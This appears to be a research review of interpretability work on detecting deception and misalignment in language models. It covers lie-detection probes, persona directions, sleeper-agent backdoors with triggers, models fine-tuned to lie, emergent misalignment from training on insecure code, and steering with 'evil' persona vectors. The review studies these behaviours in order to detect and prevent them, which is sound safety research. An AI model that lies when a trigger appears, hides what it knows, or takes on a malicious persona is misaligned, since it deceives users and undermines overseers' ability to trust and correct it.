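Al Zami and colleagues derive their persona directions from role-play. The model answers 30 questions in a role such as spin doctor or whistleblower, and a second model discards answers that are not clearly in role. The direction is the difference in means between the deceptive roles and the honest ones. An earlier version used eight deceptive and seven honest roles. Al Zami and colleagues added four characters who deny knowledge they have, and six honest counterparts.

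The extended direction averaged an AUROC of 0.899 across five kinds of lie, although it was built without labelled lies. A probe trained on instructed lies at the same layer averaged 0.778.

The hardest dataset contains questions about hazardous subjects. A lie here is a reply in which the model denies knowing an answer that it does know. The extended direction scored 0.912, which sounds impressive until one looks at the replies. Of the 139 lies, 125 deny knowledge, and so do only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that calls every denial a lie therefore has an AUROC of

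0.5 + (125/139 − 135/2000)/2 = 0.916

without reading any activations. One persona direction, built from the ten new roles alone, behaved almost exactly like this rule. At the benchmark's threshold it flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials, and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

Random directions could score just as high. Al Zami and colleagues scored 1,000 of them on each test and called the middle 95% of their AUROCs the random band. On the hazardous questions, the top of the band was 0.926, so about one random direction in forty scored at least that high. The band is this wide because the lies and most of the honest answers use different words, which makes their activations differ along many directions. An AUROC of 0.9 on such data is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents deception.

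To hold the wording fixed, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," some of which are lies and some true. They also built a second kind of direction for this case, from 60 general questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denials into the model's reply after every question, then took the difference between the two sets' mean activations on the denials. The wording of the replies can't contribute to this difference because it is the same in both sets, but the wording of the questions can. A text classifier told the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time.

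| Model | Lies / honest denials | Original persona direction | Extended persona direction | Knowledge direction | Top of random band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78 / 112 | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 494 / 729 | 0.784 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 435 / 128 | 0.504 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34 / 85 | 0.484 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

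(Gemma's replies share only their opening sentence.)

When the replies are identical, the persona directions do no better than good random directions in Llama and Qwen, but the original persona direction does better in Mistral. The knowledge direction does better than good random directions in Llama and Mistral, and barely better in Qwen. Gemma produced too few lies to support a conclusion.

This is the paper's best evidence for a direction that tracks what a model knows, but the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so a direction that responds to familiar subject matter could produce the same scores. An ordinary probe trained on instructed lies also reached 0.779 on the Llama replies, which matches the knowledge direction within the margin of error. On the full set of hazardous questions, the knowledge direction relies heavily on wording. Its AUROC there falls from 0.865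 to 0.349 when the component that separates denials from assertions is removed.

As a further control, Al Zami and colleagues drew 35 roles at random from a published list, put them through the same procedure, and split them into arbitrary "deceptive" and "honest" groups. Averaged over five kinds of lie, 97.5% of the resulting directions scored below 0.814, compared with 0.899 for the extended direction. On the hazardous questions, the 97.5% cutoff was 0.938, above the extended direction's 0.912. So deceptive roles contribute something on most of the benchmark, but not on the dataset where the new roles were meant to improve results.

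### What the original model detects in a liar's transcript

Liars' Bench includes two kinds of model fine-tuned with LoRA to lie. Soft-Trigger models answer falsely when a trigger, such as a particular greeting, appears in the conversation. Gender-Secret models have information about the user's gender but deny knowing it. The honest replies in Gender-Secret are also denials, so the form of a reply doesn't show whether it is a lie.

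Al Zami and colleagues ran the transcripts through both the fine-tuned models and the original chat models. The table gives AUROCs for the knowledge direction, with the top of the random band in brackets where they report it.

| Fine-tuned model | Read in the fine-tuned model | Read in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Soft-Trigger (greeting) | 0.943 (0.922) | 0.937 (0.911) |
| Llama, Soft-Trigger (time) | 0.940 (0.870) | 0.937 (0.918) |
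| Llama, Gender-Secret | 0.861 (0.824) | 0.629 |
| Mistral, Soft-Trigger (greeting) | 0.930 (0.900) | 0.872 (0.823) |
| Mistral, Soft-Trigger (time) | 0.946 (0.930) | 0.875 (0.858) |
| Mistral, Soft-Trigger (gender) | 0.935 (0.892) | 0.873 (0.828) |
| Mistral, Gender-Secret | 0.440 (0.765) | 0.497 (0.784) |

A control model that never learned to lie on the trigger scores 0.937 on Soft-Trigger, because the trigger is in the text for any model to read. The 0.943 from the model that did learn to lie is therefore little evidence of lie detection. Mistral's fine-tuned versions score 0.06 to 0.07 higher than the original, but their random bands rise by about the same amount, so the fine-tuning seems to have separated the two groups in general rather than specifically along the knowledge direction.

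Llama's Gender-Secret is the only case where the control supports the detector. The original model barely separates the lies from the honest answers, so fine-tuning must have changed something that the direction detects. However, the detector beats the random band by less than 0.04, the lies and honest answers differ in topic, and the same test failed completely in Mistral.

Al Zami and colleagues built the knowledge direction in the original model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned one. It scored 0.865, as good as a direction built inside the fine-tuned model. The direction therefore existed before the fine-tuning, which moved the model's activations along it. But Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had already been through alignment training, so finding out whether that training created the direction would require testing for it in Llama's base model.

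### Sleeper agents

The trigger problem also affects a well-known earlier result about sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until they encounter a trigger and then do something harmful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a model that behaves well when its prompt contains the year 2023 and badly when it contains 2024.

In 2024, Anthropic found that a simple probe could predict from a prompt whether a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The researchers asked the model whether it was doing something dangerous, filled in "yes" or "no" as its answer, and used the difference between the activations for the two answers as the probe. Although these examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, the probe reached an AUROC above 0.99, and similar probes worked for several base models, triggers and training methods. Anthropic attributes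 this to sleeper agents representing very prominently whether a prompt will trigger them.

Prompts with a trigger also differ in wording from prompts without one, so the score is evidence about the backdoor only if the same probe fails on the same prompts in a model without the backdoor. The probe might succeed there even though its yes-or-no examples contain no triggers. The knowledge direction's examples contained none either, and it scored 0.937 on Soft-Trigger transcripts in a model without the backdoor.

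*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes a replication with more closely matched prompts. Each backdoor has 100 test prompts that contain the trigger and the same 100 with the trigger deleted. This removes differences in topic, but a text search for the trigger would still classify every prompt correctly. Matched prompts therefore can't replace a reading from a model without the backdoor.

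Another possible reason the probes catch sleeper agents is that these models are too simplistic an example of deception, as Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their own probes on instructed deception. They presented a factual statement as the chat model's own reply, once after a prompt to pretend to be honest and once after a prompt to pretend to be deceptive, and the probes learned to tell the two cases apart. As in the lie-detection dataset described earlier, the label can be predicted from the prompt alone.

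"The deception direction" is as ambiguous as "the truth direction", because how well a probe performs depends mostly on the wording of that prompt. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B-it and measured how well they detected lies in other settings. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of factual statements. On one dataset of lies under pressure, the default prompts gave an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while prompts about dishonesty under pressure gave 0.697.

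When a deployed model deceives someone, it usually hasn't been instructed to. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two kinds of deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In both cases, the system prompt describes a scenario and states a fact, which the user then asks about. The instructed prompts tell the model to be honest or to deceive, either by making something up (fabrication) or by leaving something out (omission). The spontaneous prompts only give the model a reason to deceive, and a judge model labels its response.

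Averaged over the reply, the two fabrication directions had a cosine similarity of 0.519 and the two omission directions 0.435. For random directions in a space with the same number of dimensions, the figure is about 0.011. Luikham takes this as evidence of a shared component. A probe trained on spontaneous deception also transferred to instructed deception, with an AUROC of 0.999, and the best transfer the other way reached 0.918.

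It is less clear what the shared component represents. Deceptive replies in both settings contradict or omit a fact stated in the prompt, so a direction representing a mismatch between reply and prompt would also be shared. At the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins, the cosines were only 0.052 and 0.008, and probes barely predicted spontaneous deception (AUROC 0.604). This would fit a signal that comes from reading the reply, although whether the model will deceive may also not yet be determined at that point. Running the base version of Llama on the same replies would help show how much of the shared component comes from reading the text alone.

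Steering gave a different picture. Directions from the last prompt token were the poorest for detection but the best for changing behaviour. Luikham took the spontaneous scenarios in which the model had made something up and subtracted a fabrication direction while it answered again. The share of replies that became honest was

- 96.55% with the instructed direction,
- 86.2% with the spontaneous direction,
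- 35% on average with six random directions.

Arbitrary vectors of the same strength made 35% of the deceptive replies honest, so a new method that did the same would be no improvement on this baseline. The way the scenarios were chosen probably explains part of the figure. The model rarely fabricated anything without being instructed to, so many of the selected replies may have been flukes, which tend to disappear when the model answers again for any reason. Generating fresh replies without steering would show how much of the 35% is due to this.

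The two real directions still clearly outperformed the random control, despite the small number of scenarios. Random steering isn't always this disruptive. When Al Zami and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B with their extended persona direction, the rate at which it disclosed an unfavourable fact fell from 0.48 to 0.20, while two random directions gave 0.48 and 0.52. They had not selected scenarios by how the model first answered, which may explain why random steering had less effect. The effect of random vectors depends on the test, so each steering experiment needs its own random control.

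### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples explained that the same kind of code was for a security course.

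A common explanation is that the model already has a representation of malicious characters. Such a character would write flawed code without mentioning the flaws, so fine-tuning on this kind of code can reduce training error by strengthening that representation, which also makes the character's other behaviors more likely. If this is right, fine-tuning only needs to amplify an existing direction.

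The test of this explanation depends on when researchers compute the direction. If they compute it from the misaligned model, fine-tuning may have created it, so they have to find it again in the original model. Fixing the direction before fine-tuning rules this out. It also keeps researchers from choosing a direction because it changed, which would be weak evidence, since a search through millions of directions is bound to find some that changed.

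In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. They applied it to the chat version of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice, using 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They ranked the features by how much their activity increased after fine-tuning, tried steering with the top 1,000, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

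The strongest entry, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This activity rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test.

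The dictionary therefore existed before the fine-tuning, but Wang and colleagues chose which entries to study afterwards. Steering the original model makes up for much of this. If adding the direction turns GPT-4o malicious, then its later layers already responded to that direction before the fine-tuning on bad data. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned the persona in pretraining. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a dictionary fitted to a post-trained model's activations on pretraining text would also include whatever post-training had added.

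The same paper has more direct evidence about safety training. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Refusal training therefore doesn't seem to create whatever emergent misalignment depends on.

### A subspace fixed before the fine-tuning

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) used the stricter order of extracting the directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and saving them before fine-tuning any model for the main tests.

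The extraction resembles the instruction-pair method for deception. The model generates a reply under a neutral prompt, then processes that reply twice, after a system prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and after one that describes the speaker as careful. Because the reply is identical, the difference in activations reflects how the system prompt describes the speaker. Nadaf did this in four domains, including code and sports, and summarized the differences in each domain with four directions (a four-dimensional subspace).

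On average, a direction in one domain's subspace has 51.3% of its squared length inside another domain's subspace. This is 657 times the 0.08% (4/5120) expected for random subspaces. Subspaces for writing style, which Nadaf built in the same way, overlap even more, by 80.1%, or about 1,000 times chance, so a large overlap isn't specific to personas. However, about 82% of the shared persona subspace lies outside the shared style subspace, so it doesn't just represent style.

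The main experiment removes the subspace during fine-tuning. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span it, then

h′ = h − UUᵀh

deletes the part of the activation inside it. Nadaf applied this at three layers on every step of training on bad advice.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
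| Random subspace of the same size removed | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace added to the original model, strongest usable dose | 45.4% |

Adding a random vector of the same strength to the original model produced no misalignment. Because the subspace was saved before fine-tuning began, these results show that a structure capable of producing broad misalignment existed before the model was trained on the bad data.

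It is less clear whether the fine-tuning specifically needs this structure. A random subspace of the same size carries far less of the model's normal activity, so removing it is a milder intervention, and Nadaf didn't test an equally active one. Removing the structure during training also reduced the share of answers that followed the bad advice the model was trained on from 90.2% to zero, and a model that can't learn the bad advice can't generalize from it. Removing the structure only after training, while the model answered, eliminated 36% of the misalignment.

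Nadaf also looked at the first step of training, when the model is still unchanged. The first update on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first update on the same code with an educational purpose, but an update on harmless chat pushed it further in that direction than either. After full training, the models trained on the educational version were, if anything, more often misaligned (4.5–8.0%, against 1.8–5.2% for those trained on the insecure version). So at this model size, the first step is a poor guide to which data are dangerous.

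As for alignment training, Nadaf leaves the origin of the subspace open, because the model it came from was already an assistant.

### A direction the base model can't act on

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned both the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-32B on bad data, then computed a direction as the difference in means between misaligned and aligned answers. Because this direction comes from fine-tuned models, its existence alone doesn't show that it was present before fine-tuning. They therefore tested it in the original base model, where it separated misaligned from aligned answers with an AUROC of about 0.89. The AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.93 across four training runs and was at chance with shuffled labels.

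The same kind of measurement, taken in the original model, disqualified the Soft-Trigger tests, but here it supports the claim because the two studies tested different claims. Al Zami and colleagues wanted to detect a state that only the liar has, so a good score in another model counted against them. Drake and Eberstadt wanted to know whether an earlier model distinguishes malicious text from ordinary text, and a good score there suggests that it does. The score doesn't show how much of the distinction is vocabulary, because a shuffled-label control can't replace a text-only baseline.

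Steering the base model along the direction mostly made its text incoherent and did not produce coherent malicious answers. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the base model contains the representation but can't express it. To test whether the direction could cause misalignment at all, they added it to a different Qwen model that shared only its pretraining with the source model. This raised the rate of misaligned answers to 2.83%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions, a small effect that held across three training runs. Removing a misaligned model's own direction had a larger effect, cutting misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction changed little.

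Their most useful result for the question of origin doesn't involve a direction. They trained all the weights of both versions on medical advice:

| Training data | Base model: misaligned answers | Instruct model: misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good medical advice | 0.88% | 1.00% |
| Bad medical advice | 21.25% | 22.12% |

The base model, which had no post-training, became misaligned just as often. Emergent misalignment in this model therefore doesn't depend on alignment training. Drake and Eberstadt say that the persona predates post-training, but they don't claim that ordinary text created it, because Qwen's pretraining data may include text written by aligned assistants.

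Drake and Eberstadt disagree with Nadaf about whether there is one persona. Nadaf compared models trained on medical, financial and sports advice and found that their activations shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for randomly generated adapters. Drake and Eberstadt found a cosine of 0.57 between their financial and sports directions, but it fell to 0.04 after whitening, which rescales the axes so that activations vary equally along all of them. The strongest overlap after whitening, between code and medicine, was only 0.27. The studies differ in model size and training method, but the choice of measure may explain much of the gap, because directions computed from real activations tend to share the high-variance axes.

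Their results on prevention also seem to conflict. Nadaf stopped misalignment by deleting the persona subspace during training. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona during training on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, while steering along random directions lowered them. But these are different operations. Deleting a component keeps it at zero however the weights change, whereas the weights can change to compensate for subtracting a fixed vector. Here they apparently overcompensated, which became visible once the steering stopped. Both results suggest that training on bad advice uses the direction.

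### Tracing persona features to web text

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the pretraining text from which models might have learned these personas. They fine-tuned four open chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on harmful advice and, separately, on good advice from the same fields. Using published sparse autoencoders, they listed the features that were more active in the misaligned version and picked about 30 per model whose descriptions seemed relevant.

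One in five of these entries induced misalignment when added to a model trained on good advice. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad data. Entries drawn at random from the same lists almost never did this, so the selection did pick out entries linked to misalignment. But they were selected after the fine-tuning, as in OpenAI's study, and in models that were already trained as assistants.

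Vetter and colleagues then ran one million web pages through each model and ranked the pages by how strongly they activated each of 23 effective entries. The top pages included descriptions of villains on fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. The pages came from the open corpus used to train Olmo 3, because the developers of the models studied haven't published their pretraining data.

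This shows what the entries respond to, but not where they came from. Even an entry created by post-training would have a list of pages that activate it most. The Gemma 3 entry, for example, is highly active on villains, but also on requests that an assistant switch to an "evil" mode, which could have come from recent web text or from the model's safety training. Vetter and colleagues call the link correlational and say that adding or removing such pages during pretraining would settle whether it is causal. A less conclusive option is to follow a persona direction through pretraining checkpoints, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did.

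They could run a smaller test, fine-tuning the chat models on the pages. For 21 of the 23 entries, training on the top 1,000 pages made the entry more active. The training did not make the models coherently misaligned. Even after a language model had turned the pages into questions and answers, at most 4.6% of replies were misaligned, and 32% of replies in the run with that rate were incoherent.

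Questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from scratch on the same themes worked better. Fine-tuning on them made as many as 10.4% of Gemma 3's replies misaligned while fewer than 10% were incoherent. Synthetic pairs based on random web pages led to 4.0% misaligned replies at the same learning rate, so the themes matter as well as the format. One explanation, suggested by Vetter and colleagues, is that the persona comes from pretraining and fine-tuning attaches it to the assistant. On this account, stories about villains teach a model how villains talk, but examples in which the assistant gives a villain's answers also teach the model to associate that way of talking with the assistant.

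## When directions form during pretraining

Finding a direction in a base model shows that it formed during pretraining, but not when or from what text. Earlier checkpoints can show how much text the model needed before the direction appeared, which properties it learned before others, and whether a direction settled early or kept changing. They can also rule out some of the training data as the source. In Olmo 3, for example, a direction that already exists at 13 billion tokens can't come from the instructions added later in midtraining, though it could still come from chatbot transcripts among the ordinary web pages.

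The most detailed evidence of this kind concerns persona vectors. For deception, no published study seems to have followed a probe through pretraining.

### Persona vectors in Olmo 3

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four traits through 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, nine of them from the first 100 billion tokens. The traits were evil (wanting to harm or manipulate people), sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Because a base model only continues text, they described a character called Alex and let the model complete a sentence about him, such as what he would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. To extract the evil vector, they described Alex as malicious in some prompts and kind in others.

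GPT-4.1-mini then scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that passed 50 on both. The persona vector v is the difference between the mean activations on the two kinds of continuation. They steered with

h′ = h + cμv/|v|

where μ is the average length of an activation at that layer in the model being steered. With c = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation. This scaling matters because activation lengths vary widely across the early checkpoints, so a vector of fixed length would be a strong push at one checkpoint and a weak one at another. The effect of steering is the change in the judge's score on 20 neutral prompts.

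The first usable vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness came from the checkpoint at 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.22% of the way through pretraining. At 4.2 billion tokens, the model's text was incoherent. At 8.4 billion, it could write coherently about Alex, a character meant to be malicious, but didn't make him malicious enough.

Steering already had visible effects on these early models. At 21 billion tokens, the model continued a sentence about how Alex would deal with business competitors. Without steering, it wrote that Alex made products nobody else could, but with the evil vector, it wrote that he decided he had to kill them.

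The traits developed at different rates. Steering a checkpoint with its own evil vector raised the score by 9.7 points at 12.6 billion tokens and 20.4 points at 29.4 billion, with no clear growth after that. The effect for impoliteness rose from 16.9 points to 38.1 at the end of pretraining. The first usable humour vector appeared at 21 billion tokens. There was none at 38 billion, and steering with humour vectors never raised the score by more than 9 points in the base model. It is harder to tell when sycophancy developed, because its effect was not statistically significant at four of the first seven checkpoints that gave a vector.

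Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran two controls at five checkpoints, at the same layer and strength as the real vectors. One was a random direction. For the other, they flipped the label of each continuation with probability one half and recomputed the difference in means. Both controls had effects near zero, and the real vectors' effects were 3 to 10 times as large. For sycophancy, the controls lowered the score in 8 of 10 comparisons, while the real vector raised it by as much as 42.5 points. Each comparison used only three random draws, too few to reveal an occasional strong one, but the gap is wide enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

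### Steering the finished assistant

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also added vectors from each pretraining checkpoint to Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the fully post-trained model. They conclude that vectors from very early checkpoints still steer it, but their detailed results support this much better for some traits than for others. In the table, "ns" marks effects that were not statistically significant.

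| Trait | Tokens at first usable vector | First vector, steering its own checkpoint | First vector, steering Instruct | Final base vector, steering Instruct | Instruct's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 12.6 billion | +9.7 | +0.1 | +11.3 | +19.4 |
| Sycophancy | 12.6 billion | +12.1 | +4.7 | +7.1 | +20.1 |
| Impoliteness | 12.6 billion | +16.9 | +0.8 (ns) | +9.6 | +20.6 |
| Humour | 21.0 billion | +1.2 (ns) | +0.2 (ns) | +1.2 | +8.6 |

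The first evil vector raised Instruct's score by 0.09 points out of 100. This was statistically significant, presumably because the unsteered scores barely vary, but far too small to matter in practice. Evil vectors from later in the first 100 billion tokens raised it by up to 3.4 points. Impoliteness vectors had no significant effect on Instruct until about 3 trillion tokens, halfway through pretraining. Only sycophancy vectors had a substantial effect from the start. The controls covered only steering a checkpoint with its own vector, so it is also unclear what a random vector would do to Instruct.

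Part of this weakness comes from the target model. A vector extracted after 29 billion tokens of pretraining raised the evil score by 11.9 points in the version of Olmo 3 that had only supervised fine-tuning, but by only 1.4 points in Instruct, which also went through preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Instruct can still be steered, since its own evil vector raised the score by 19.4 points.

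The results from late in pretraining are stronger evidence that the assistant inherited these directions. At 5.93 trillion tokens, just before midtraining, the evil vector raised Instruct's score by 8.0 points and the impoliteness vector raised it by 6.9, about 70% as much as the final base model's vectors did. The sycophancy vector from that checkpoint worked slightly better than the final one. Most of what transfers to the assistant therefore formed before the model trained on the instructions in the midtraining data.

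### The replication in Apertus

Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the study on Apertus 8B, an open multilingual model with different training data. Its first public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining, so they couldn't confirm how early the vectors form. The evil and impoliteness vectors already worked at that checkpoint, while the sycophancy vector's effect fell just short of statistical significance.

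They then applied vectors from every checkpoint to the final base model and to Apertus Instruct. These are the results for the first and last checkpoints:

| Trait | Tokens when extracted | Steering the final base model | Steering Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 210 billion | +2.8 (ns) | +2.6 |
| Evil | 15 trillion | +14.0 | +4.5 |
| Sycophancy | 210 billion | +16.1 | +3.5 (ns) |
| Sycophancy | 15 trillion | +26.3 | +29.8 |
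| Impoliteness | 210 billion | +11.1 | +9.4 |
| Impoliteness | 15 trillion | +24.2 | +28.7 |

Evil vectors have little effect on Apertus Instruct, whichever point in pretraining they come from. Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe those from before 13 trillion tokens as almost ineffective, but the final vector's effect is also small, at 4.5 points. The largest effect, 9.2 points, came from the vector at 420 billion tokens, although they applied that one at twice the strength.

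The results for the final base model are more informative about early vectors because alignment training can't have affected those results. The first evil vector had little effect on that model, and evil vectors became reliable only from about 3 trillion tokens. But the first sycophancy and impoliteness vectors had at least roughly half the effect of the final ones. So early evil vectors fail in Apertus at least partly because the direction changed during pretraining.

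### Whether an early vector is the same feature

In Olmo 3, the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final base model's vectors, and the similarity rose steadily during training. A similarity of 0.3 is far higher than random directions would give, but random directions are a weak comparison, as explained earlier.

A better comparison is between evil vectors extracted from the same model in different ways. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted three from the final base model, using the descriptions of Alex, short dialogues and stories. The cosines between these vectors were below 0.5, but all three vectors increased evil. The vector from descriptions worked slightly better on dialogues than the vector from dialogues did (21.5 points against 18.8). Since two vectors from the same model can differ this much and have the same effect, a cosine of 0.3 between vectors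 from the beginning and end of pretraining doesn't rule out a common feature.

However, the overlap alone doesn't explain how well each early vector transfers. If v is the final vector with its length set to 1, an early vector u of the same length is

u = 0.3v + 0.95w

where w has length 1 and is at right angles to v. Suppose w had no effect and the judge's score rose in proportion to the strength of steering. The first vector would then have 30% of the final vector's effect. In Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the actual figures are about 1% for evil, 8% for impoliteness and 66% for sycophancy.

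For sycophancy, either something outside the overlap must contribute, or the overlap must be larger than 0.3. A two-dimensional map of the vectors gives some support to the second explanation, because only the sycophancy vector stayed close to its starting point throughout pretraining. The low figure for evil may mean that a weak push has no visible effect on an assistant trained to be harmless.

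Successful transfer doesn't prove that two vectors represent the same thing either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a simple reason. For small changes, adding a vector v to the activations changes the model's output scores by approximately Jv, where the matrix J records how sensitive each score is to each entry of the activation. If Jn = 0 for some vector n, then

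J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

so v and v + n have the same effect even if they point in very different directions.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also computed vectors for five traits, including truthfulness, in two ways. The cosines between the two versions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet text generated with each version got similar trait scores. This is weaker support than the algebra, because the scores could also be similar if neither vector changed the text much.

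It would help to know how specific the early vectors are. If the first evil vector is closer to the final evil vector than to the final impoliteness vector, and raises evil more than impoliteness, it already represents something specific to evil. In the two-dimensional map, the traits were separate from the start, but evil and impoliteness moved in parallel.

Part of the change in direction may come from the text used to extract it rather than from the model's representation. Each checkpoint wrote its own continuations, and their content changed during training. For example, the malicious continuations became more sadistic early in pretraining. A vector extracted from crueller stories would point in a different direction even if the model represented cruelty the same way throughout.

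Another approach avoids comparing separately computed vectors. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once. It computes a single list of feature strengths f from all the checkpoints' activations on a text, then rebuilds each checkpoint's activation with that checkpoint's own dictionary:

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

Here x̂_c is the rebuilt activation for checkpoint c, D_c is that checkpoint's dictionary and b_c is a constant. A feature is identified by the texts on which it is active, so it can remain the same feature while its direction changes from one checkpoint to the next. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses a crosscoder to track features across checkpoints because separately trained dictionaries learn partly different features and are hard to match.

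In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used crosscoders to study subject-verb agreement. Pythia 1B's accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. OLMo 1B's accuracy had mostly levelled off by 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing until 3 trillion.

Individual features didn't always develop steadily. One Pythia feature, which detected the word piece "man", contributed to agreement at 1 billion and 286 billion tokens but hardly at all at 4 billion. According to *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, most features begin to form around the same point in training, and more complex ones form later. A crosscoder trained on the Olmo 3 checkpoints could show whether the same features are active on malicious text at 13 billion and 6 trillion tokens.

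### What generated text cannot date

The extraction method needs a model that can write coherent text expressing the trait, so it can't test an untrained network. The method failed at 4.2 billion tokens, but the model may already have had a representation of evil that let it distinguish malicious text from kind text written by someone else. Moskvoretskii and colleagues acknowledge this and treat 0.22% as a conservative estimate, because the method can date a vector too late but not too early.

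This holds for whatever difference the vector captures, but that difference might be vocabulary rather than malice, since the malicious and kind continuations also use different words. A vector that only made violent words more likely could still produce a story about killing business rivals, which the judge would score as evil. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule this out, because it removes the difference in vocabulary along with the difference in character. A vector might therefore appear before the model represents malice as anything more than a set of words.

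Using the same texts at every checkpoint would solve part of the problem. Researchers could run malicious and kind continuations from the final model through each earlier checkpoint and compute the difference in mean activations. They could include even the untrained network, because the earlier checkpoints would only have to process the text, not generate it. They could then look for the point in training at which the checkpoint's vector separates new texts better than both the untrained network's vector and a text-only baseline.

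Probes don't require a model to generate text. Bao and colleagues could test a randomized Llama for a truth direction because the statements came from a dataset.

### Probes across checkpoints

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, ran the first large study of this kind. They used 360 pretraining checkpoints of Amber, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and trained a linear probe on the last token's activation at each of its 32 layers. The probes covered five properties:

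- truthfulness, using answers from the benchmark TruthfulQA
- toxicity, using statements about minority groups
- privacy, using judgements about sharing personal information
- fairness, using stereotypes about race, religion, profession and gender
- robustness, using sentences in which the researchers had changed the case of 5% of the letters

On all five datasets, probe accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers. But a probe can be accurate on these data even if the model understands little. The robustness probe only has to detect odd capital letters. These change the tokens, so a probe on a network with random weights might detect them too. The other datasets may contain clues in their wording, so the early rise is weak evidence that Amber had learned about truthfulness or fairness.

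Qian and colleagues steered AmberChat, the instruction-tuned version of the model, by adding a truthfulness vector computed from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining. This raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 39% to 73%. A vector computed from AmberChat itself raised it to 70%, so the one from pretraining worked at least as well. The pretraining vector also slightly reduced general ability, with accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU falling from 37% to 34%.

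A newer study, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), deals directly with the problem of wording. Reblitz-Richardson probed a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model at 37 checkpoints, from the untrained network to about 76 billion tokens of training. His standard moral probe compared sentences that differed in one loaded word, such as "betrayed" against "greeted". His compositional probe kept the action the same and changed its context. For example, lying to protect a brother is morally different from lying to humiliate him, but neither "protect" nor "humiliate" determines the moral judgment without the rest of the sentence. He also probed for sentiment and grammatical word order.

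The table gives the point at which average accuracy across layers first reached 0.70. One thousand training steps are about 2.1 billion tokens.

| Probe | Accuracy from word counts | Steps to reach 0.70 | Accuracy at 36,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, one loaded word | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Moral, compositional | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Grammar | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

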